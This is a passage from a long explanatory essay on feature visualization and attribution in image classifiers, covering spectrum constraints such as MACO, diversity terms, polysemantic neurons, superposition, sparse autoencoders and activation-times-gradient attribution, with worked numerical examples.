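The network processes the transformed image, and the program backpropagates the gradient through the transformations to the Fourier coefficients. The method uses no total variation penalty, blur or learned prior. Pictures in the article show that preconditioning works better with transformations than alone, but the article has no measurements of how much each contributes.

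Szokalski and Modrzejewski later tested similar techniques one at a time in Stable Diffusion. They compared raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Damping the high frequencies of the gradient improved the pictures for four of six raw channels and worsened the picture for one. Smoothing and total variation helped the raw channels, but smoothing spoiled the autoencoder features. For one of those features, stronger transformations turned a muddy texture into cables, which also appear in the images that activate it. The transformations therefore changed which maximum the optimization found, as well as reducing noise.

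Random starting images produced only noise in their tests, so they started from images that Stable Diffusion had generated with the feature amplified. They made that comparison before tuning the other regularizers, so it doesn't show that the full 2017 recipe would fail from a random start. They judged all the pictures by eye and tested only one layer of one model.

Recent papers still use these techniques. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimization often produces high-frequency artifacts, and it uses the rotation, scaling and cropping that come with Lucent. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes autoencoder features using random transformations and penalties on total variation and large pixel values. Such images may look natural to us, but *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that networks process them largely along different paths from natural images.

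### A fixed spectrum for deeper networks

GoogLeNet was three years old when the article came out, and the article's method works poorly on many newer networks. Fel and colleagues say that practitioners used more and larger transformations as networks got deeper, but that no number of them is enough on modern architectures. To find out why, they used the 2017 method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy in the high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

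Preconditioning slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't prevent it, and in a deep enough network they still appear. This bears on the question that "Feature Visualization" left open.

Fel and colleagues therefore replaced the slowdown with a hard constraint. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r, the strength of its wave, and a phase φ, which determines where the crests fall. Their method, MACO, fixes every r at its average over a set of natural images such as ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

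x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

MACO fixes the magnitude of each frequency in the image at the average for photographs and optimizes only the phase. High-frequency energy therefore can't exceed that average, and the program has half as many numbers to adjust. This choice is based on experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. MACO needs 256 steps, and its two transformations are added noise and random crops that keep about a quarter of the image on average.

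The team made 500 class images with each method. On all three networks, MACO's images were closer to real photographs of their class. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of realism where lower is better, improved modestly, from 250 to 231 on FlexiViT and only from 318 to 313 on ResNetV2. Other networks' ability to recognize the images improved more. VGG16 correctly classified 90% of the MACO images made from ResNetV2, compared with 20% of those from the 2017 method.

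An ablation in the same paper suggests that the fixed magnitudes account for only part of MACO's improvement. On FlexiViT, MACO without its transparency mask, which fades out unimportant areas, had an FID of 208. Removing the random crops raised this to 299, and removing the noise as well raised it to 325. The 2017 method without any transformations scored 313. On this measure, the magnitude constraint alone did no better than the 2017 method, although it scored slightly better on closeness to the class's photographs.

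The team also tested 174 people. Each saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the copy that would activate a given output unit more. People shown MACO images did significantly better than people shown images from the 2017 method, who did not differ significantly from people shown no images. This is stronger evidence than the realism scores, because participants had to predict what the network does. The test covered only class outputs, not hidden units.

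MACO gives all its images the same spectrum before any masking. If a unit detects a fine, regular grating, MACO can't give that grating more energy than photographs have on average at its frequency. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal something informative, such as a spurious feature. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) nevertheless uses MACO to visualize the neurons behind a decision, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) calls it probably the latest addition to the field.

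### Copying the statistics of photographs

By then, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) had already found that MACO's images, like those of the 2017 method, repeat the same pattern many times when the network is large. It attributed the repetition to the objective, because a pattern that appears ten times activates a channel more than one that appears once. VITAL optimizes an image to match the distribution of activations that real reference images produce inside the network, instead of maximizing the activation.

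The program does this by sorting a channel's activations and those for the reference images from largest to smallest, pairing them in order, and reducing the squared differences. Suppose the channel's activations at four positions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the reference activations are 2.0, 0.1, 0 and 0. The first position has to become much more active and the other three less, which leaves one strong pattern in place of three weaker ones. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a hidden neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most, and the program weights each activation by how much it contributes to the neuron. Without those weights, grass could appear in the visualization of a beak detector because birds often stand on grass. Total variation and a penalty on large pixel values still play a minor role.

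Görgün and colleagues showed the class images to CLIP, a separate network that matches images with descriptions. The table gives the percentage for which CLIP chose the right ImageNet class:

| Network visualized | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
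| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 17.5 | 10.3 |

The differences are very large, but MACO's numbers are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that other networks recognized 82% to 97% of their images from ResNetV2. Even ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the MACO images that Görgün and colleagues made from it. The two studies used different networks, and image size may also matter, since Fel and colleagues made images 512 pixels wide and the comparison with VITAL used 224.

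A high score for VITAL is also weaker evidence about the network than it seems. The loss for a class has no term for the class's logit, and its targets come from photographs of the class. If those photographs show dumbbells with arms attached, the image should tend to include an arm even when the network's decision doesn't depend on it. VITAL is a long way towards dataset examples on the article's spectrum, so it shares their main risk, misleading correlations. Weighting by contribution is meant to reduce that risk, and it is part of the standard method for hidden neurons.

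In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's images received better ratings than its competitors' images, and participants' descriptions of them were closer to the true class. In one part of the study, participants judged how well a neuron's picture matched the image crops that most activate it. This comparison favours VITAL because the method takes its targets from the same kind of crops. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image and two to three minutes for a hidden neuron, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

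Zhou and colleagues went back to learned priors in 2026, with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise step by step. They also rejected the search for a single best image. In a space with many dimensions the most probable point can be very untypical. If each of 150,528 numbers varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image is all zeros, a uniform grey, while nearly every actual sample lies about 388 units away from it. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from

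q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images, s is the activation and β sets the strength of the pull. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images. For larger β, each denoising step adds a push along the gradient of the activation, which the program computes on the model's current guess at the finished image.

Zhou and colleagues tested 100 autoencoder features of DINOv3, a large vision model, after adjusting the competing methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a common idea, without knowing which method had made it. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS and 1.92 for MACO. The raters' written descriptions also agreed somewhat more for EnergyDPS.

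These ratings measure clarity, and the features have no known correct labels to check them against. A diffusion model can make almost anything look like a clear photograph, which is the objection to learned priors that Olah and his co-authors raised in 2017. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior over natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses. EnergyDPS is also slower than MACO and needs more memory.

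## Showing the variety of things a neuron responds to

An optimized image can be free of noise and still mislead readers about what a neuron responds to. Optimization searches for the image that raises the activation most, so it returns one extreme case. Suppose a dog detector's activation reaches 10 for a close-up of a dog's face and 9.5 for a dog seen from the side. Every run that finds the maximum will produce a face. The image correctly shows that faces activate the detector, but most readers would conclude that it detects faces and not whole dogs. *Feature Visualization* describes this as seeing only one "facet" of what a feature represents.

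Dataset photographs can show a neuron's range of responses better than optimized images, because a researcher can look for photographs that activate it strongly, moderately and barely. Optimization normally produces one very positive example and, if the sign is reversed, one very negative one. Restarting the optimization from different noise may not add much variety, because most of Erhan and colleagues' restarts in 2009 ended in roughly the same pattern.

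### Borrowing variety from photographs

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, changed which parts of the network could contribute to a class's score. That score is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. Suppose units 1 and 2 of that layer respond to hay seen from close up, and units 3 and 4 to hay in the distance. Optimizing the score through all four produces a jumble of both. Wei and colleagues grouped a class's photographs by their activations in this layer, and then let only the units active for one group contribute. With units 3 and 4 switched off, the gradient no longer asks for distant hay. (*Feature Visualization* summarizes the method a little differently, as optimizing for the centres of the clusters.)

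They applied the same method to positions. With only the top of the image switched on, the "monastery" class produced domes; with only the middle, it produced windows, and with only the bottom, doors. When they switched off random halves of the units instead, different halves produced different styles, and changing the starting noise made less difference.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, left the objective alone and changed the starting image:

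1. Record the activations in a late layer for each of a class's roughly 1,300 training photographs.
2. Reduce each photograph's 4,096 activations to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a plane with t-SNE.
3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, and start the optimization from that blurry average.

For "grocery store", the method produced images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", it produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, whereas a single run might try to draw several at once. For hidden neurons, the method clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that most activated the neuron.

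The starting image makes these results harder to interpret. One of the "bow tie" images shows a cat wearing one. An average of 15 such photographs presumably already contains a rough cat, so we can't tell from the result how much the cat contributes to the score. The researchers set the number of facets to ten, so that number isn't a finding either. The network even ranked another class first for some of the images, labelling two of the grocery stores "custard apple" and "fig".

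### The diversity term

*Feature Visualization* shows the variety of things a neuron responds to by optimizing several images together, without using photographs. The objective includes a diversity term that favors images that differ from one another. According to the contribution notes, Mordvintsev introduced the diversity term and Olah refined its use.

The article's version comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting one image in the style of another. For each image, the program computes the Gram matrix of a layer's channels:

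G(i, j) = Σ layer_n[x, y, i] · layer_n[x, y, j]

The sum runs over all positions x, y, so an entry is large when channels i and j are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term then compares every image a with every other image b:

C = − Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here vec(G) is the matrix G written as one long list. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are at right angles.

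Take a layer with two channels and two positions. In image A, both channels have an activation of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. In image B, channel 1 is active only at the first position and channel 2 only at the second. The matrices are

G_A = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and G_B = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

As lists, these are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 1. Their dot product is 2 and their lengths are 2 and 1.41, so the cosine is 2 / 2.83 = 0.71. The double sum counts the pair twice, which gives C = −1.41. Two identical images would give −2, so making them differ in this way raises C by 0.59.

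The diversity score depends on which channels are active together. Moving both patterns in A to the second position leaves G_A unchanged, so drawing the same thing elsewhere in the image doesn't improve the score. Scaling up every activation equally doesn't help either, because doubling them all multiplies the whole matrix by four and leaves the cosine the same.

The program adds C, multiplied by some weight, to the usual objective. With a weight of 1, A and B score higher than two identical images as long as switching to them lowers activation by less than 0.59. This weakens the argument that whatever appears in an optimized image helps to activate the unit, because something can now appear just to make one image unlike the others. "Feature Visualization" acknowledges that the pressure to differ can produce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes, and that the term can take many forms whose benefits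 are not yet well understood.

### Guess, revise, check

Feature Visualization gives its best lesson in method with unit 143 of mixed4a. It first shows a single optimized image, which has eyes and edges that curve only downward. It notes that one might infer from this image that the unit detects the tops of dog heads.

"Feature Visualization" then shows several images made with the diversity term. Some have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward, so the unit apparently doesn't need eyes or a downward curve. The fur remains, and the article's revised guess is that the unit mostly detects fur texture. According to the article, dataset examples broadly fit this guess. They include a photograph of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

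The spoon is better evidence than any of the dogs, because both guesses predict that photographs of dogs will activate the unit, but only the second allows for a spoon. But photographs picked for their high activation can't show how often fur fails to activate the unit. To find that out, one would have to collect pictures of fur without looking at their activations, then run the network on them.

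The procedure also works in higher layers. For unit 9 of mixed5a, the diverse images show several types of ball. *Feature Visualization* uses this example to show another fault of the diversity term: the images can differ in unnatural ways. A person would like to see soccer balls in one image and golf or tennis balls in another. But an image that mixes soccer and golf balls also differs from one that mixes golf and tennis balls, so mixtures can score well on the cosine measure too. Clustering photographs separates such cases more naturally, but according to *Feature Visualization* it will probably be less helpful for understanding how the network behaves on different data.

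### Cats, foxes and cars

Some neurons respond to varied images that share one idea, such as fur or balls. Unit 55 of mixed4e is harder to explain, because its diverse images show cats and foxes but also cars. *Feature Visualization* calls such neurons "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggests that neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding neural nets. One example is enough to support that modest claim, but it doesn't show how common such neurons are.

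*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first essay in a series on the connections between neurons, returns to unit 55 and calls it polysemantic. It says the unit responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and doesn't mention foxes. Small discrepancies like this are expected when people describe pictures by eye.

Their glossary distinguishes polysemantic neurons from other neurons that respond to several cases. For example, one unit detects dog heads in any pose. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and the unit responds to both. A person would expect the network to combine these related cases, whereas a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated ones, such as cats and cars.

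The cats and cars might still have something in common. Headlights, for instance, might resemble eyes. Olah and colleagues reject any subtle shared feature because the visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. If the images came from the diversity term, this evidence isn't conclusive, since whiskers in one image and a bonnet in another might be there only to make the images differ. A better test would be to cover the eyes and headlights in real photographs and see whether the activation falls.

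The idea that one neuron can stand for several things is much older than the article. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to Hinton in 1981, and finds an example in the supplement to the 2016 paper on facets. It matters most when following a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can consider those one at a time.

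### Directions in activation space

If single neurons aren't the right units, combinations of them might be. The article describes these combinations geometrically, as directions in activation space. For a layer with two neurons, this space is a plane, and an input that activates them by 3 and 1 is the point (3, 1). The first neuron is the direction (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Any other direction combines the two, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs. For example, the point (3, 1) has an activation of 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.6 along (0.6, 0.8). Feature visualization works for every direction in the space because the program can maximize this sum as easily as a single neuron's activation.

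Some directions come from adding neurons. "Feature Visualization" adds a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and gets a black and white mosaic. It compares this to arithmetic on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Adding two neurons doesn't guarantee a blend, because an image with activations of 10 and 0 has the same total as one with 5 and 5. A blend appears only where a single image can activate both neurons well, so other pairs may not blend.

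The article also interpolates between neurons, by maximizing

(1 − t) · a₁ + t · a₂

for values of t from 0 to 1, where a₁ and a₂ are two channels' activations. To make the sequence look better, the authors add a small alignment objective that encourages similar activations in lower layers, and they let the images share some of their coordinates. Part of the smoothness therefore comes from these aids, and a gradual change in the pictures isn't evidence that the network itself treats the two features as neighbours.

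Feature Visualization states that almost nothing is known about how to select meaningful directions, or whether any are particularly meaningful. The Building Blocks of Interpretability (2018) takes directions from the activations of real images by factorizing them, and Activation Atlas (2019) does so by averaging them.

### Are neurons better than random directions?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded that meaning belongs to the space of activations as a whole, because single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random directions. Using images the network hadn't trained on, they compared those that most activated a single neuron with those that had the highest activation along a random direction. In a small network for handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron were digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one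 random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions also seemed to belong together in AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. The researchers judged these similarities by eye.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled a dataset in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with the area labelled, say, "lamp". The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover, calculated over the whole dataset. A channel counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two 100-pixel regions pass it if they share eight pixels (8 / 192 = 0.042).

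They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that every new coordinate mixed all the old channels. The number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotation loses no information and a network that undoes it afterwards classifies exactly as before.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations, while the score covers the whole dataset. The top few images can make a direction look more consistent than it is. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the later study, the top images for one combination of channels looked like a highly consistent set of heads, but the combination scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single channel.

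*Feature Visualization* takes a position between the two, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons. Its figure can't support the comparison with neurons, because it shows only directions hand-picked for being interpretable. Bau and colleagues show that neurons are more interpretable than random directions, which leaves open whether some other set of directions would be more interpretable than neurons.

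### Why a network might mix cats with cars

*Zoom In* offers an explanation for mixed neurons, based on the network's weights. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by their windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from everything else, the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

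Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect on purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions arranged in a regular pentagon.

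Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the reading is 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small threshold can remove the 0.31. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, the reading is only 0.19 along each of their directions and 0.62 along the direction of feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. Superposition therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. It also makes mixed neurons unavoidable, because two axes can't line up with five directions. An axis that points along feature 1 also gives positive readings for that feature's two neighbours.

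More neurons leave far more room, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights can produce them even when a network has more neurons than features. So a neuron like unit 55 is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still presents superposition as a hypothesis, and notes that clean and mixed neurons can occur in the same layer, perhaps because the most important or frequent features get their own neurons.

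### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, a program might be able to find them from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder tries to write each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where the d's are feature directions, the f's are how active each feature is (never negative), and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's, so the autoencoder prefers explanations with little total activity.

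With two neurons, "cat" might be the direction (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "car" (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) could then be a cat and a dog, each with strength 1, or a car with strength 1.41. Both fit equally well, but the penalty is lower for the car, so the autoencoder represents the activation as a car. This is correct if cats and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this to GoogLeNet's early layers, from the first convolution to mixed3b. Researchers had already found neurons there that each detect curves in one orientation, but there were gaps between the orientations. The autoencoder found features that fill several of these gaps. It also split up the activity of unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. Three features accounted for most of that activity: one for each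 curve and one that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty, the double feature shrank and the single ones grew. This trend is consistent with Gorton's suspicion that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder. But the penalty determines which combination of features scores best, so the trend alone doesn't show which features the network really uses. Gorton calls the work a very early report based on examples.

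According to the same paper, Lucent's copy of InceptionV1, which readers might use to reproduce the Distill figures, differed slightly from the original in one normalization step. This changed the network's behaviour significantly, and Gorton submitted a correction.

The dog-fur unit and the cat and car unit are in later layers. Bozoukov (2025) studied these layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, using a sparse autoencoder variant that keeps only the 32 strongest features for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoders had 16 times as many features as the layer has channels, or 8,192 for a block of 512. Bozoukov found features for animals facing left or right in mixed4b, and features for particular kinds of dog in mixed4d and mixed4e. The paper gives only examples of the features and doesn't break down unit 55. Visualizations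 of these features tended to be very abstract, so Bozoukov relied on photographs to interpret the features.

Other papers have extended the method. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) trained a related model on mixed3b to group features that are rotated or mirrored versions of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score for how close a neuron comes to responding to only one thing, which matched people's choices very well on 1,000 pairs of neurons. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a network that classifies aircraft.

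By 2026 there were serious doubts about whether autoencoders find the features a network uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features reappear when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. If autoencoders were finding features already in the network, we would expect much better agreement. The paper also cites tests in which plain logistic regression on the activations detected concepts better than the autoencoder's features did.

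*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) revived the comparison with random directions. The researchers built autoencoders in which either the feature directions or the choice of which features are active was constrained to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the network's behaviour. The researchers conclude that current measures can't confirm that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

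The evidence for Gorton's curve detectors is stronger than scores of this kind, because Gorton also tested them on artificial curves of known radius and orientation, so the right response was clear in advance. A feature for animals facing left has no equally simple test, and the evidence for it still comes mostly from looking at pictures.

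## Combining visualization with attribution in one interface

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens with the example of a photograph of a puppy beside a kitten. To work out why GoogLeNet would favour "Labrador retriever" over "tiger cat", a reader needs to know how active each detector was and how much its activity changed the answer. The article's interfaces show both on one screen in different ways.

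### A cube of activations

The interfaces differ mainly in how they divide the cube of activations described earlier. For mixed4d, the layer behind the opening figure, the cube has 14 by 14 positions and about 500 channels, or roughly 100,000 activations for one photograph.

A cell is one neuron, such as the floppy-ear detector at the tip of the puppy's ear. A column of cells through all the channels shows what the network detected at one position, and a slice across all the positions shows where it detected one thing. A column and a slice share only one cell, so figures made from columns and from slices can give quite different impressions of the same layer.

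### Pictures in place of numbers

An activation vector is hard to read because its entries are just numbered. In the blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan give "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of what researchers normally find out, and remark that this isn't much help even to experts. A semantic dictionary puts a picture where the neuron's number was. The program does the following:

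1. Run the photograph through the network and read off the activation vector at one position.
2. Put the feature visualization of each channel next to that channel's activation.
3. Sort the pairs from the strongest activation to the weakest.

Suppose the position is on the puppy's ear, and the strongest activations are 10 for a long-fur channel, 4 for a floppy-ear channel and 1 for a snout channel. The reader sees three pictures in that order. The pictures don't depend on the photograph, so the program can make them in advance and update the list at once as the reader moves the pointer. Hovering makes it easy to see that a convolutional network runs the same detectors at every position, and only their activations change.

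Building Blocks argues that describing features in words loses information that pictures keep, even though words take up less room. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how far the ears droop, how long they are and what surrounds them. If all of these were labeled "floppy ear", the reader couldn't tell why the network has more than one. Other things look familiar but have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn features that match no human idea.

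This is a good argument against labels, but pictures lose information too. Each entry shows one extreme example of what the detector responds to, so a neuron that mixes cats with cars might appear as a cat. Anyone discussing the figure also has to put it into words, as the article does whenever it mentions the floppy ear. With pictures, though, readers can compare the detectors before labelling them.

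### One picture for each position

A semantic dictionary covers a single position. To show the whole photograph at once, the article makes one optimized image for each position, using the entire activation vector as the direction to maximize. On the puppy's ear, the objective would be

10 · a₁ + 4 · a₂ + 1 · a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations that the new image produces in the long-fur, floppy-ear and snout channels. Arranged in a grid, the images form a mosaic of the photograph. A reader who moves from mixed3a to mixed4d sees edges give way to more sophisticated shapes and parts of objects.

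The mosaic merges all the detectors at a position into one picture, so it can't show what each one contributed. It also leaves out how strongly they responded. The activation vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) point in the same direction, so they produce the same picture, although the first is ten times as long. To fix this, the article scales the area of each cell by the length of its vector, which gives the picture for (3, 4) ten times the area.

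The code for these grids contains a further step that the finished mosaics don't reveal. In *Activation Grids*, a notebook released with the article, the first version optimizes the 196 images for mixed4d independently. The results are somewhat incoherent, with some dog snouts facing left and others right, because an activation vector in a high layer can fit several different images. The second version builds image i as

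0.7 · uᵢ + 0.5 · (gᵢ₁s₁ + gᵢ₂s₂ + … + gᵢ₆s₆)

Here uᵢ is specific to image i, the six images s₁ to s₆ are shared across the grid, and each g is larger where a position's activations resemble the corresponding group. Any image is still possible because uᵢ can take any value, but similar positions now tend to get similar images. If neighbouring cells both show a snout facing left, that may be due to the shared images rather than anything the network detected about direction.

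### Activation times gradient

The mosaic can show that the network detected a floppy ear, but the ear may have made no difference to the answer. To estimate how much it mattered, the article multiplies the activation by the gradient of the class's logit:

attribution(i, k) = a(i) · ∂z(k) / ∂a(i)

where a(i) is the activation of neuron i and z(k) is the logit of class k. Suppose that on the puppy's ear, raising the floppy-ear activation by 1 would raise the Labrador logit by 0.5, while raising the long-fur activation by 1 would lower it by 0.1. Then the attributions are

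floppy ear: 4 × 0.5 = 2

long fur: 10 × (−0.1) = −1

The semantic dictionary lists long fur first because it is the more active of the two. Attribution reverses the order and shows that the fur counts against the Labrador. If the snout channel has a gradient of zero, the whole position has an attribution of 2 − 1 = 1. In general, a position's attribution is the dot product of its activation vector and the gradient. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses the same formula.

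Multiplying by the activation may look arbitrary, since the gradient already measures how sensitive the logit is. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, justify it with two investments whose total value after ten years is

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show where an extra euro would earn the most. But if someone has put 1,000 euros into the first investment and 10 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives 1,050 and 100, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, which measures the effect of an input compared with a baseline. In the Labrador example the baseline is an activation of zero, so the attribution estimates how much the logit would fall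 if the detector had not activated.

The attribution method is defined only in a footnote, and in words. The main text says the exact method doesn't matter for the article's purposes, because a designer could replace it with another and keep the interface. That is reasonable for someone designing an interface, but a reader who wants to know whether the ear really contributed to the Labrador classification needs the method to be right. The article concedes that no method is clearly right yet.

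### Where the method fails

Activation times gradient is exact when the logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, because each activation's effect is then independent of the others. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the relationship between mixed5b, the last block, and the logits as linear, so the method is exact there. For earlier layers, the method assumes that the gradient stays constant as an activation falls to zero.

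The simplest failure occurs when the output is the product of two inputs, a · b. If a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6. The gradient for a is b and the gradient for b is a, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives both inputs a credit of 6. The total is 12, twice the actual output. Each 6 is correct in the sense that setting either input to zero would remove the whole output. The mistake is treating them as shares of a total, which is hard to avoid in an interface that adds up attributions.

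Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid the double counting with a method called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

attribution(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

For the product with a baseline of zero, both inputs grow together along the path. The gradient for a rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so a gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for b averages 1, so b gets 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions now add up to the product, 6, which is a property called completeness.

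However, the even split depends on the path. If a rises from 0 to 2 while b is still zero, the output doesn't change, so a gets nothing. When b then rises from 0 to 3, b gets all 6. In the opposite order, a gets all 6. Nothing about the function a · b makes one order a better choice than the other, or than the straight path.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, give a reason to doubt that better rules would settle the question. They considered methods that meet three common requirements: attributions add up to the change from the baseline, an input that never affects the output gets zero, and the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. For smooth models, they proved that the attribution from any such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear.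 In the example, integrated gradients has a remainder of −3 for each input, which reduces the attribution from 6 to 3. The methods therefore agree where the model is nearly linear but can differ elsewhere. They also report that there is still no consensus on what a correct explanation would be.

GoogLeNet's blocks don't multiply activations by each other, so this exact case doesn't arise between mixed3a and the logits. But ReLU can cause a similar error. With a = 2 and b = 3 as before, ReLU(a + b − 4) is 1 and both gradients are 1. The attributions are therefore 2 and 3, although removing either input would lower the output by only 1.

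Max pooling causes trouble when the interface compares positions, because the largest activation in a neighbourhood gets full credit while a nearly identical neighbour gets none. For spatial attribution, the article replaces this with a smoother rule that shares out the gradient in proportion to the activations. Take a neighbourhood with activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and an incoming gradient of 1:

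| Activation | True gradient | Attribution | Smoothed gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The program also cancels the checkerboard patterns that strided pooling leaves in the gradient. The resulting map is easier to read, but it no longer follows the gradient of the actual network, and in this example the total attribution drops from 4 to 3. The article gives the reason, which is to keep noise from dominating the demonstrations, in the same footnote as the definition. A reader who only uses the figures won't know that some of the smoothness comes from this change to the gradient. Reproducing the change can also be awkward. A programmer who adapted such a rule from TensorFlow to PyTorch wrote in a forum post, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, that the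 code was very slow and could run out of memory.

### The Labrador by position and by channel

The usual way to display attribution is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to a class. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raises two objections to saliency maps. The first is that a single pixel means little without the pixels around it, and its value changes with brightness and contrast. The second is that a saliency map covers only one class at a time and doesn't let the reader examine any point further.

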